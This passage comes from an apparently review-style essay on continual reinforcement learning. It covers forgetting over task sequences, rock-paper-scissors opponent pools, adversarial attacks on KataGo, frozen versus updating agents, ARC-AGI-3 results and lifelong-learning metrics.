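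The length of the task sequence changed the results. After ten tasks, EWC scored 1.60 and a variant that gradually relaxes its protection of older tasks scored 1.55. After 100 tasks, the variant still scored 1.45, but EWC had dropped to 0.23 because its penalties had accumulated until the network could hardly learn anything new. Larger teams also forgot more. In medium-sized kitchens, forgetting with the EWC variant rose from 0.06 with two agents to 0.82 with four.

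Continual World and MEAL both give the agent a label for the current task and, in their standard form, a separate output layer for each task. In MEAL, removing the separate layers cut scores to about a third of their original level. These benchmarks therefore test whether agents keep and reuse skills, but not whether they can detect a change, which agents would have to do in the label-free setting that Meinert and colleagues want.

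In some experiments, large pretrained models seem to forget much less. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents on five environments in turn, including a crafting game and a grid world with written instructions. It found that the agents kept their earlier skills and transferred well to later environments. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models also forgot little under plain fine-tuning, the method that failed in Continual World. This required a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh experience, and updates restricted to a small set of added parameters. Removing any one of the three caused severe forgetting.

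*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that models may have seen older test data during pretraining, which can hide forgetting. On a newer set of problems that combine images and text, models trained by reinforcement learning forgot earlier tasks.

### Many tasks, few rules

Sceptics can object that a generator may produce an enormous number of tasks that differ mainly on the surface. XLand has about 200 basic conditions and up to three options of three conditions each, which allows more than 10³⁷ two-player games. But its objects come in three colours and four shapes, and the controls and physics are the same in every game. Swapping purple for yellow throughout a game creates a new game with almost nothing new to learn. The same objection could be made to *CRoSS*, a suite of simulated robot tasks by Denker (2026), because it produces many of its tasks by varying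 the look and structure of line-following and object-pushing scenes.

Transfer requires some shared structure. Albrecht and colleagues deliberately gave all of Avalon's tasks the same reward and dynamics, after earlier work on Atari games had found little transfer between games, or even interference. The objection therefore applies more to the conclusions researchers draw from such tests than to the tests themselves, because the number of tasks in a family is a poor measure of its breadth.

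The XLand agent learned more than a list of games, but it also learned to rely on a regularity of the task generator. No training landscape had a pit that a player could not leave. In a hand-written task with a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there, although it could have built a ramp across. In another hand-written task, it built a ramp to a platform that had none, which it had never needed to do in training.

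Transfer also tends to weaken when researchers withhold whole skills or types of goal from training, rather than only particular combinations. XLand's agent coped with new games made from familiar conditions, but the agent in XLand-MiniGrid did badly on new types of goal. He et al. found that practice on combined tasks helped only modestly when a test required a skill missing from training, such as working in several dimensions. A stronger test of general learning would withhold whole types of rule from training, then let the agent practise under them and measure how much faster it learns than an agent starting from scratch.

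## Can agents learn to beat opponents that adapt?

Even in a familiar game, a new opponent can choose its moves by a rule the agent has not seen before. In rock-paper-scissors the payoffs are simple and known, so an agent can win a long match only by working out how its opponent chooses moves. If the opponent is trying to do the same, the agent also has to avoid being predictable.

### Forty-three opponents

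In 1999 the computer scientist Darse Billings announced a contest for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo. He barred purely random play because it was certain to finish in the middle of the table (Billings, 1999, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*). A second contest followed in 2000. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs from these contests to test learning agents. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, so scores run from −1,000 to 1,000. Each program has access to every move of the current match, but not to its opponent's identity or any record of earlier matches.

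The organiser included 18 of the programs as simple opponents for others to exploit. One always plays rock, one cycles through the three moves, and one takes its moves from the digits of pi. Another plays whatever beats its opponent's most frequent move so far, which is close to fictitious play. The other 25 are contest entries, and most try to predict their opponent. Unlike the scripted rivals in AgarCL, these predictors record the player's habits during the match, so the reward for each move changes even though their code does not.

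### Guessing what the opponent guesses

Iocaine Powder, written by Dan Egnor, won the first contest. It starts with several predictors of the opponent's next move. One kind searches the match for earlier occurrences of the last few moves and predicts that the opponent will repeat the move it played next. If the opponent has usually played rock after two scissors in a row, and has just played scissors twice, this predictor predicts rock. Iocaine Powder does this with six lengths of history. It also uses a count of the opponent's moves and a random guess.

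A program that simply trusts its predictor is easy to trap, because an opponent can set up a pattern and then break it. Iocaine Powder therefore derives six strategies from each predictor, as *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* explains. Suppose the predictor expects the opponent to play rock:

1. Play paper, which beats rock.
2. If the opponent has foreseen paper, it will play scissors, so play rock.
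3. If the opponent has foreseen rock, it will play paper, so play scissors.

An opponent that foresaw scissors would play rock, which leads back to the first strategy, so the second-guessing stops there. The other three strategies assume that the opponent uses the same predictor on Iocaine Powder's moves. If the predictor predicts rock, the opponent will play paper, so Iocaine Powder should play scissors. Two more rounds of second-guessing give paper and then rock.

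The six strategies always cover all three moves, so the program still has to choose among them. Because it sees the opponent's move in every round, it can calculate how each strategy would have scored in the match so far, and it follows the most successful one. The random guess limits losses against a stronger opponent. Its expected score is zero, so it tends to have the highest score once all the other strategies are losing.

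Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, extended this design with more predictors and more advanced history matching, and won the second contest.

### Return and exploitability

Lanctot and colleagues score a player by its return and its exploitability. Return is the player's average score per match against a program drawn at random from the 43. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent could win from the player per match. Finding the best response among all possible policies would take too much computation, so they normally use the largest average win that any of the 43 programs achieves against the player.

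| Player | Return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 3.7 |
| Best reinforcement learner (PopRL) | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5.0 |
| Language model with 70 billion parameters | 201 | 46 |
| RussRocker4, a contest entry | 172 | 530 |
| Best learner based on regret minimisation | 165 | 16 |
| Each move with equal probability | 0 | 9.3 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Return alone is not enough to judge an agent. RussRocker4 does well on average, yet one program in the pool wins 530 points from it in a typical match. Ranking agents by exploitability alone would favour the equal mix, which is safe but wins nothing even from weak players. The equal mix has a true exploitability of zero. Its measured 9.3 comes largely from taking the highest of 43 noisy averages, so differences of a few points in the last column mean little.

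Lanctot and colleagues rank the players by return minus exploitability. PopRL scores 247, behind Iocaine Powder at 250 and Greenberg at 284. This score gives a point lost to a player's toughest opponent the same weight as a point of average return, but a designer who expects mostly weak opponents could reasonably weight the two differently.

### What the learners learned

Standard algorithms did badly when they trained against copies of themselves. Q-learning with a memory of one round had a return of −531, and DQN had a return of −194. But with a memory of ten rounds, Q-learning had a return of −0.5 and an exploitability of 8.6, much like the equal mix. There are about 3.5 billion possible ten-round histories, and training lasted at most a billion rounds, so the agent can't have learned much about most of them.

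Training against the pool worked far better. IMPALA, the algorithm used in the Avalon tests, reached a return of 220 with a recurrent network. PopRL extends this agent by also training it to identify which program it is playing, and by sometimes matching it against another PopRL agent that is still learning and can exploit its habits.

Lanctot and colleagues measured how much of this skill carried over to new opponents by training the IMPALA agent against 33 programs and testing it against the other 10, using 50 different splits. Its return against the unfamiliar programs was between 120 and 130, so it had learned something general about such programs, although it did much better against those it had practised on. Its return rose by another 11 to 16 points when it also learned to identify its training opponents.

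The language model, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had no training on the game. Its prompt contained the moves so far, and the researchers' code played whatever beat the model's top prediction for the next move. A version with 7 billion parameters had almost the same return as the largest one (199 against 201), but its exploitability was much higher (165 against 46). The larger model mainly did better by losing less to good predictors. It lost to Iocaine Powder by an average of 29 points, compared with 149 for the smaller model.

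### Language models against fixed rules

Later studies have compared language models with people. Two of them use data from Brockbank and Vul (2024), whose participants played 300 rounds against a program, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Each fixed-rule program followed a rule, such as playing the move that beats its own previous move, 90 per cent of the time.

Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, analysed the matches of 218 people against seven such programs. People won 58 to 67 per cent of rounds against the four simplest programs. They won about 40 per cent against two whose next move depended on who had won the last round, and 34 per cent, no better than chance, against the most complex one.

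The researchers then tested an agent based on the language model GPT-4o. It proposes rules in words that the opponent might be following, scores each by how well it predicts the opponent's moves, and acts on the best one. Recent predictions count more towards the score, so the agent can drop a rule that stops working. It won 74 to 77 per cent of rounds against most of the simple programs but did badly against one that copied the player's last move. GPT-4o without this procedure did no better than chance against all but one of the programs. When the researchers told the agent its opponent's rule, it won more than 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven. The agent could usually act on a rule it knew, so its main difficulty was thinking of the right one.

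A fixed rule can even beat a language model. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, against two programs that react to the outcome of the last round. One program repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its last one. Against this program, the models averaged 4.5 more wins than losses and people averaged 2.0. The other program repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move that its last one beats. People averaged 6.4 more wins than losses against it, but the models averaged 6.4 more losses than wins, although random play would have averaged as many wins as losses. The program doesn't predict its opponent's moves, so the models' own habits must have happened to suit its rule.

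Newer models do better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B with 411 people. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each of 15 programs, some with fixed rules and some adaptive. Against the fixed rules, the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. Neither the models nor the people could exploit the most complex rule, and GPT OSS 120B got worse as its matches went on.

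Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, gave seven model configurations, including GPT-5, records of matches between other players and asked which strategies from a given list had produced them. Lengthening the record from 100 to 1,000 rounds did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. A simple statistical method, which picks the strategies that make the record most probable, was right every time at every length, so the records contained enough information and the models failed to use it.

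### When the opponent watches back

The adaptive programs in the study by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues look for patterns in the player's moves and always play the move that beats the one they predict. A player that worked out how such a program predicts moves could therefore win every round. Against the two hardest adaptive programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won only slightly more than a third of rounds, about what they would win by choosing each move at random with equal probability. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third, so these programs were exploiting them.

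The researchers also searched for short computer programs that would predict each player's choices. The program that fitted people counted the opponent's moves. Those for the Gemini models counted which move followed which, and the one for GPT 5.1 used an even larger table. None of them allowed for an opponent that was modelling the player in return, as Iocaine Powder's second-guessing does. These programs fit the players' behaviour but may not reflect how the models actually choose. The experimenters told people that their opponent's strategy was fixed, and they based the models' prompts on the same instructions. The opponent's code was fixed, but this instruction may have discouraged players from suspecting that the opponent was learning their habits.

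A language model can avoid losing to an adaptive opponent without predicting its moves. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) presents a prompting method that makes a model's choices follow the required probabilities more closely. With this method, a model that saw no past moves scored close to zero on average in 100-round matches against programs that saw all of them and were designed to exploit patterns. A score near zero against a strong opponent can therefore come from either good prediction or good randomising, and only matches against weaker opponents can distinguish the two.

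Even when an agent finds a winning strategy, its opponent may be about to learn how to counter it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies a player that tries out a strategy in practice games and must decide when it is reliable enough to use in the next game. The opponent learns from the same games. If the player's stopping rule depends only on those games, the opponent can work out when practice will end and fix its weakness just before the player uses the strategy. Lyu and Xu prove that no such rule can reliably pick a strategy that still works. The player has to base its stopping time partly on a random number that the opponent can't see.

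Even then, the player needs far more practice than it would against an opponent that never changes. Suppose the target is to win at least 60 per cent of games, the player's strategy currently wins 70 per cent, and a 5 per cent risk of choosing a strategy that has dropped below the target is acceptable. Leaving out constant factors, Lyu and Xu's formulas give 480 practice games, compared with 72 against an unchanging opponent. If the opponent can reduce the strategy's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point per game, the 10-point margin may disappear after 100 games. This is a worst case, and few real opponents would time their improvements so well.

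### A frozen champion

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but its network stops changing when training ends, so it can't correct the weaknesses an opponent finds. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained to beat it. For an adversary, the fixed KataGo is part of a stationary environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for its weaknesses. The most effective attack exploited KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring. It worked even when KataGo's search used ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

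KataGo's developers responded by adding positions based on the attack to its training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of its games against itself started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained adversaries still beat the defended networks. One won 91 per cent of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023. It used a new tactic that led KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Each defended network was frozen while an adversary trained against it, so the adversary again had a fixed target to learn from.

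These weaknesses were hard to see from KataGo's record against ordinary opponents. Like RussRocker4 in rock-paper-scissors, it had a high return but was also highly exploitable, as the adversaries showed.

### Partners who change

Adapting to a partner is a different problem, because being predictable helps. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints to help the team play the cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25. Agents that train only with copies of themselves can play at a superhuman level together, but they develop private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that means "play your leftmost card". A partner who doesn't know the convention will misread the hint. Hanabi also has no policy like the equal mix that would guarantee a fair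 result with any partner.

*Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021) turns this difficulty into a benchmark called Lifelong Hanabi. The learner meets a series of partners with different strategies, while the game's rules and scoring stay the same. The researchers measure how similar two partners are by how well they score when playing together. Established lifelong learning methods had to trade off adapting to new partners against remembering how to play with earlier ones, much as in the task sequences of Continual World. The partners in these tests did not learn, but preliminary experiments with partners that did were extremely difficult for the methods of the time.

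### Who is in the pool?

All these results depend on the choice of opponents or partners. The 70-billion-parameter model's return of 201 in rock-paper-scissors is an average over 43 programs. It won more than 800 points per match against each of six programs, and those six account for two thirds of its return. Its average against the other 37 is 79, and it lost on average to 15 of them. A designer could raise or lower the model's return by adding or removing programs that always play rock.

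Programs that did well in one trial or contest did not always do as well in the next. Before the first contest, MegaHAL's author reported that it scored 17.5 times as much as the next best program in a trial. It came third in the contest, according to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA). Iocaine Powder won that contest but came third in the next, against a new field.

A program's rank also depends on the scoring rule. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* describes two rankings. One added up the scores from all matches, which rewards large wins over weak programs. The other counted only matches won and treated anything between −50 and +50 as a tie, so it rewards a program that beats every opponent by slightly more than 50.

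A limited pool of opponents also makes players look less exploitable than they are. Lanctot and colleagues trained Q-learning and IMPALA agents separately against each of the 43 programs. The best of these agents won 420 points per match on average, compared with 316 for the most successful opponent in the pool. An adversary trained against a particular player, as in Go, therefore measures exploitability better than a fixed list of opponents does. It still gives only a lower bound, because a better adversary might win more.

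No such remedy exists for return, because it has to be averaged over some population of opponents. Tests on held-out programs help, but the held-out programs came from the same contests and often used similar methods. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that their scores apply only to this game and this population. They suggest trying larger collections of programs, and a continual version in which opponents join and leave over time, so that an agent would have to prepare for strategies it has not yet faced.

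## Must an agent keep updating its parameters to keep adapting?

Iocaine Powder's code never changes, but it adapts to each opponent by using a record of the match to choose its moves. KataGo's network also stayed fixed while adversaries played it, but KataGo carries no memory from one game to the next, so it kept losing in the same way. Researchers disagree about how much an agent can adapt through memory alone. Some argue that an agent in a changing world must keep updating its parameters. Others train an agent once, freeze its parameters, and rely on its memory to change its behavior.

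### The case for learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues argue for continued updating in what they call measurable deployment, where the agent can't reach the best policy with the capacity, data and computing time it has, but still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing. They reason that no policy within the agent's reach is best for everything it will meet, so an agent that stops learning wastes the reward signal. Solved games such as draughts fall outside this setting. A robot vacuum cleaner in a home may too, because it gets so little feedback.

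They list four sources of change after deployment: the agent's own actions, outside causes such as worn hardware, people's revised goals, and situations that training never covered. The fourth source follows from the big world hypothesis and can arise even if the world doesn't change. It includes rare disasters that the agent had in effect treated as impossible.

Their main commercial cases are Cursor Tab and Lyft's matching system. Cursor reported that its continually retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. Lyft reported millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Cursor's figures come from its blog, and Lyft's come from a paper by its staff.

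The figures suggest that continued learning can work commercially, but they don't isolate its benefit. Behdin and colleagues don't compare either system with a frozen copy that has a good memory of recent events. Cursor's frequent updates also have a technical cause. Its training method needs data from the current model, so each update makes the earlier data stale, even if programmers' habits have barely changed.

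Behdin and colleagues built the Rusting Pendulum for a controlled comparison. An agent has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction at the hinge grows over 250,000 steps, without resets. Every 30,000 steps, they froze a copy of the agent and ran it separately. The later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning in an ordinary pendulum, but in the rusting one, the copies got worse as friction grew because they had never learned to push hard enough.

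However, the frozen copies had no memory and received only the rod's present position and speed. An agent that remembered its last observation and action could estimate the friction from how much the rod had slowed. If it had practised with many levels of friction beforehand, it might have kept the rod upright without updating its parameters. The experiment therefore doesn't test the rival position.

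### Adapting with fixed parameters

That position is easiest to follow with two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2. After each pull, there is a 2 per cent chance that they swap. A designer can train a network for this in four steps:

1. A simulator creates a new life, choosing at random which arm starts as the better one and when the arms swap.
2. Before each pull, the network receives its last action and reward, together with its memory of earlier pulls, and picks an arm.
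3. After many lives, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the more rewarding behaviour more likely.
4. When training ends, the designer freezes the parameters. From then on, only the memory changes.

Always pulling the same arm earns 0.5 per pull on average, so training can beat that only by making the choice depend on recent rewards. The best rule tracks b, the probability that A is currently the better arm. A win on A or a loss on B multiplies the odds, b/(1 − b), by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A loss on A or a win on B divides them by 4. The agent then allows for a possible swap:

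b ← 0.98b + 0.02(1 − b).

It pulls A if b is above one half and B if b is below. It doesn't need to explore, because pulling either arm gives the same amount of information about both.

After a long run of wins on A, b levels off at about 0.97. If the arms then swap and A fails three times in a row, b drops to 0.89, then 0.65, then 0.33, and the agent switches to B without changing its parameters.

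A recurrent network can learn this rule without the designer programming it, by keeping something equivalent to b in its internal state and revising it after each pull. An attention-based network, such as the transformers used in chatbots, instead keeps a list of past pulls, called its context, and calculates a weight for each one. It can learn to approximate the same rule by giving recent pulls more weight.

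Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey this approach. They write the agent's belief in a possible task ξ as proportional to

p(ξ) × Π p(o′, r | o, a, ξ),

where p(ξ) is how likely the task was at the start, and the product runs over every remembered step, with o the observation, a the action, and o′ and r the observation and reward that followed. A successful agent need not calculate this, but it must do something with the same effect.

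The product gives old and new evidence equal weight. A network trained only on lives without swaps would learn to do the same, so its frozen parameters would encode the long-memory learner's fault. If the arms swapped after the network had pulled the better one 100 times, it would need about 100 more pulls to switch.

Run and Ding ask whether the training data contain cases where once-useful evidence becomes invalid, and whether training rewards the agent for changing its behaviour in response. If not, they doubt that a bigger network or a longer context will reliably help, because a longer context can also hold more outdated evidence. Old conditions may return, so the agent shouldn't delete all its old evidence. Run and Ding recommend testing each memory method on one case where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should recover it.

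Their survey leaves out multi-agent learning because other agents make the changes strategic. This excludes the learning opponents that make rock-paper-scissors non-stationary. In the two-armed example, the rule for b relies on the swaps being random. An opponent that controlled the swaps and could predict the agent's choices would always put the worse arm where the agent was about to pull. The agent would then earn 0.2 per pull, less than the 0.5 it could get by choosing at random. Language models had similar difficulty against the hardest adaptive programs in rock-paper-scissors.

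### AdA

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, applied this kind of training to more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Its agent, AdA, trained in a version of XLand with production rules, some of them hidden from the player. During training, AdA had one to six trials at each task, and each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The objects returned to their starting places between trials, but AdA kept its memory, so it could use the first trial to find out which objects combine and the later ones to combine them faster.

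With its parameters frozen, AdA adapted to new hand-written tasks about as quickly as trained human players. This required a large attention-based memory and a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the limit of AdA's ability. Plain recurrent networks failed to adapt, although one had done well in Forager's switching task, where the agent only had to distinguish two sets of rewards.

AdA quickly discovered rules that stayed fixed throughout a task's trials, and the team cleared its memory before the next task. So during training, it never had to keep anything in memory for longer than four minutes or discard a rule that stopped being true partway through a task.

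### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) tests the same ability in language models. The agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. The score compares how many actions the agent takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time, so it measures how much experience the agent needs as well as whether it succeeds.

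ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. In one common failure, the models correctly identified an action's immediate effect but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

Part of the difficulty was memory, because the official test software discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored about three times as high when the company kept its reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

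ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other also keeps its reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the first setup and 99.9 per cent with the second. With little reasoning per move, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent, so keeping earlier reasoning raised the score more than increasing the reasoning per move did. With retained reasoning and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

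ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give scores for other recent models:

| Model | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A frozen model can therefore learn an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as a person if it keeps its own reasoning. Behdin and colleagues had called it an open question whether a finite context could support exploration and show which past actions led to a reward, but it can do both in games of this length.

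But the models acquired this ability through training. Between May and November, OpenAI's score without retained reasoning rose from 0.43 to 70.3 per cent as the company released new models with new parameters. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a form of continual learning, but object that people, not the agent, decide when it happens. On that broad definition, the ARC-AGI-3 results came from both fast adaptation within each game and slow parameter updates between model releases.

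The games are also easier to learn from than many real settings. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. When an action fails, the agent can rule out bad luck and conclude that its theory of the game is wrong.

### Notes that outlast the context

An agent whose history no longer fits in its context needs somewhere else to keep what it has learned. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-weight language model that plays ARC-AGI-3. The model tests guesses about a game in short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. The files remain when older text drops out of the context. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices, so the score doesn't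 measure what the files contributed.

An agent can also write its notes as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as code, check the code against everything observed so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games this way, compared with 13.33 per cent in the official setup. The researchers used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. This can only raise the total, but it is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

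The two positions are harder to separate when an agent can write and run code. Such an agent could write a Q-learner, train it on the agent's recent experience and use it to choose actions, while the agent's own parameters stay frozen. So an agent can in principle keep learning without updating its own parameters, but it still has to recognise when to write such a program and what data to give it, and those abilities depend on its original training.

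Stored lessons also become outdated. Run and Ding discuss language-model agents that save advice, summaries or working code for later attempts, and warn that written advice can still sound fluent and authoritative after it has become wrong. If an agent in the grid writes "collect beans, avoid onions" and the rewards then swap, nothing in the note shows that it is out of date. Searching the notes for whatever earned the most makes this worse, because the best results may all date from before the swap. The agent needs to record when and under what conditions each lesson held, and retest it when rewards fall.

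Some people prefer frozen parameters for safety, because developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before releasing it. Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. Lyft's developers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and compared policies by alternating them in live service before the global launch. But an agent that acts on its notes can still change its behaviour when its parameters are frozen. Inspectors can at least read those notes, whereas ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra retained.

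### What would separate the positions

An agent that keeps updating its parameters should have an advantage when the task changes in ways that training did not cover. Suppose the two arms stop giving rewards at random, and a pull now gives a reward of 1 if it is on a different arm from the previous pull and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the rule for b will get a reward when it switches arms, get nothing from the next two pulls of the same arm, and then switch again. It will keep getting a reward on only one pull in three, while alternating would give a reward every time. A Q-learner that uses its previous pull as its state and sometimes explores would soon learn to alternate.

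A network trained on a wider range of games might also detect the pattern, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that this range can be very wide. The test therefore has to withhold whole kinds of rule from training and compare a frozen agent with an updating one that has the same memory. Tang and colleagues compared frozen and updating agents in Forager, where freezing the recurrent agent reduced its reward even though both sets of rewards were familiar. That agent was tiny compared with a modern language model, so the result may not apply to models of that size.

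Long lifetimes also test whether an agent can learn from differences too small to detect without a lot of data. Suppose programmers accept 30 per cent of code suggestions in one style and 31 per cent in another. This difference reaches two standard errors only after about 17,000 suggestions in each style. Cursor Tab handles enough requests to collect them quickly, but they wouldn't fit usefully into one programmer's context. A file of running totals could store the result if someone had thought to count those two styles. Parameter updates can pick up thousands of such small differences without anyone specifying them in advance.

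Tasks that build on one another would show whether notes can replace learned skill. ARC Prize describes a single game in which GPT-6 Astra, using a sandbox for running code, wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat, and then modelled moving patrols. But it made a new set of tools for each game, so this doesn't show whether playing many games would make later ones easier.

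Researchers could test this by giving four copies of one model the same long series of related tasks. One copy would keep nothing between tasks, one would keep files, one would update its parameters, and one would do both. Each would get the same amount of computation, including any used to reread files, and the researchers would occasionally repeat old tasks to check for forgetting. If the copy that only kept files learned later tasks as fast as the copies that updated their parameters, even when new kinds of rules appeared, the case for updating parameters after deployment would be much weaker.

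## What does a score on these tests show that a standard benchmark does not?

To compare an agent that updates its parameters with one that only keeps notes, we need to measure how well each learns over a long lifetime. Standard reinforcement learning benchmarks mostly measure instead how good an algorithm's policy is after a set amount of training under fixed rules.

### Fixed games and changing worlds

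Three standard benchmarks are especially common. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs games for the Atari 2600 console. MuJoCo simulates jointed bodies that an agent must make walk, run or reach. Procgen has 16 arcade-style games with levels generated by a program.

In Atari, researchers usually train an agent on one game for 200 million frames and rescale its score so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 1. If random play earns 100 points and the human 1,100, an agent with 2,100 points scores 2. A MuJoCo score is the reward per episode. Procgen agents train on a few hundred levels and then play new ones, so their score also measures how well a policy generalizes to new levels of the same game.

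Tang and colleagues point out that an Atari game needs only 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes for its program, whereas the original DQN has over 1.7 million parameters. At four bytes each, the parameters take up about 1,600 times as much memory as the game.

The table compares these benchmarks with the changing testbeds, including Switching ALE, in which a single agent moves from one Atari game to another.

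| Test | Resets | Changing reward | Several tasks | Hidden state | Cost of a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Yes | No | No, a new agent for each game | Little, if the agent sees the last few frames | 200 million frames |
| MuJoCo | Yes | No | No, a new agent for each task | None | 1 to 10 million steps |
| Procgen | Yes | No | Many levels of one game | Little in most games | 25 or 200 million steps |
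| Switching ALE | Yes | With the game | One after another | Little | 20 million frames per visit to a game |
| Continual World | Yes | With the task | One after another | None, and a label shows the task | 20 million steps |
| Jelly Bean World | No | On a schedule | Yes | The schedule and most of the map | Up to 10 million steps, with growing memory use |
| Forager | No | On a schedule | In some versions | The schedule and most of the map | 10 million steps, at up to 100,000 per second |
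| AgarCL | No | No, but speed and view change | No | Most of the arena | 160 million frames, over a week for SAC |

In the tests without resets, researchers usually report the total reward an agent collects while it learns, so recovering slowly from a change lowers the score. But the total doesn't show whether the agent recovered slowly, got worse over time or was mediocre throughout.

### Scores that follow a change

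A running average of reward over a short enough window shows when an agent got worse. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step, loses 0.1 per step for 5,000 steps after a swap, and then earns 0.1 again. A 1,000-step average falls to −0.1 and is back at 0.1 by 6,000 steps after the swap. A 100,000-step average never falls below 0.09.

Khetarpal and colleagues list quick recovery after a change among the things a continual learner should achieve. Recovery time is more informative when every agent has to reach the same level of reward than when each has to regain its own earlier level. Suppose one agent earned 0.10 per step before a change and takes 20,000 steps to regain that level, while another earned 0.02 and takes 1,000. If changes come every 100,000 steps and the first agent earns nothing while recovering, it still averages 0.08 per step, about four times as much as the second.

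An informed baseline can provide that level. In Forager, this baseline was a search program that knew every reward. The lifelong learning measures in *L2Explorer* (2022) and *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) instead compare the agent with an expert trained on a single task, on both the performance reached and the experience needed. A third possible baseline is an agent that starts with a fresh network after every change.

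Each of these baselines measures something different. Suppose that after the tenth change an agent averages 50 points, a fresh agent 60, a single-task expert 90 and a search program 100. The agent's earlier training has left it 10 points below where it would be if it had started again. The expert gains another 30 points from much longer practice on the current task. The last 10 points may be out of reach for any agent that has to discover the rewards for itself.

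The difference in score between an agent that keeps learning and its frozen copy measures the effect of further parameter updates. The comparison has to cover all the recurring conditions. If two sets of rewards alternate and the agent has just adapted to one of them, the frozen copy may do equally well until the next swap. Even over many swaps, a difference of zero doesn't show that the agent can't adapt, because it may be adapting through memory rather than parameter updates. A negative difference means that further learning lowered the agent's score.

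Behdin and colleagues note that average reward over a whole life is a meaningful measure only if the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts, and that this condition fails if some mistakes are irreversible. If an agent breaks a machine in its first week and can earn nothing afterwards, its long-run average is zero however sensibly it behaves from then on. They recommend considering alternatives such as deviation regret, which evaluates an agent by what it does in the situations it actually meets.

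### Tuning for a life of unknown length

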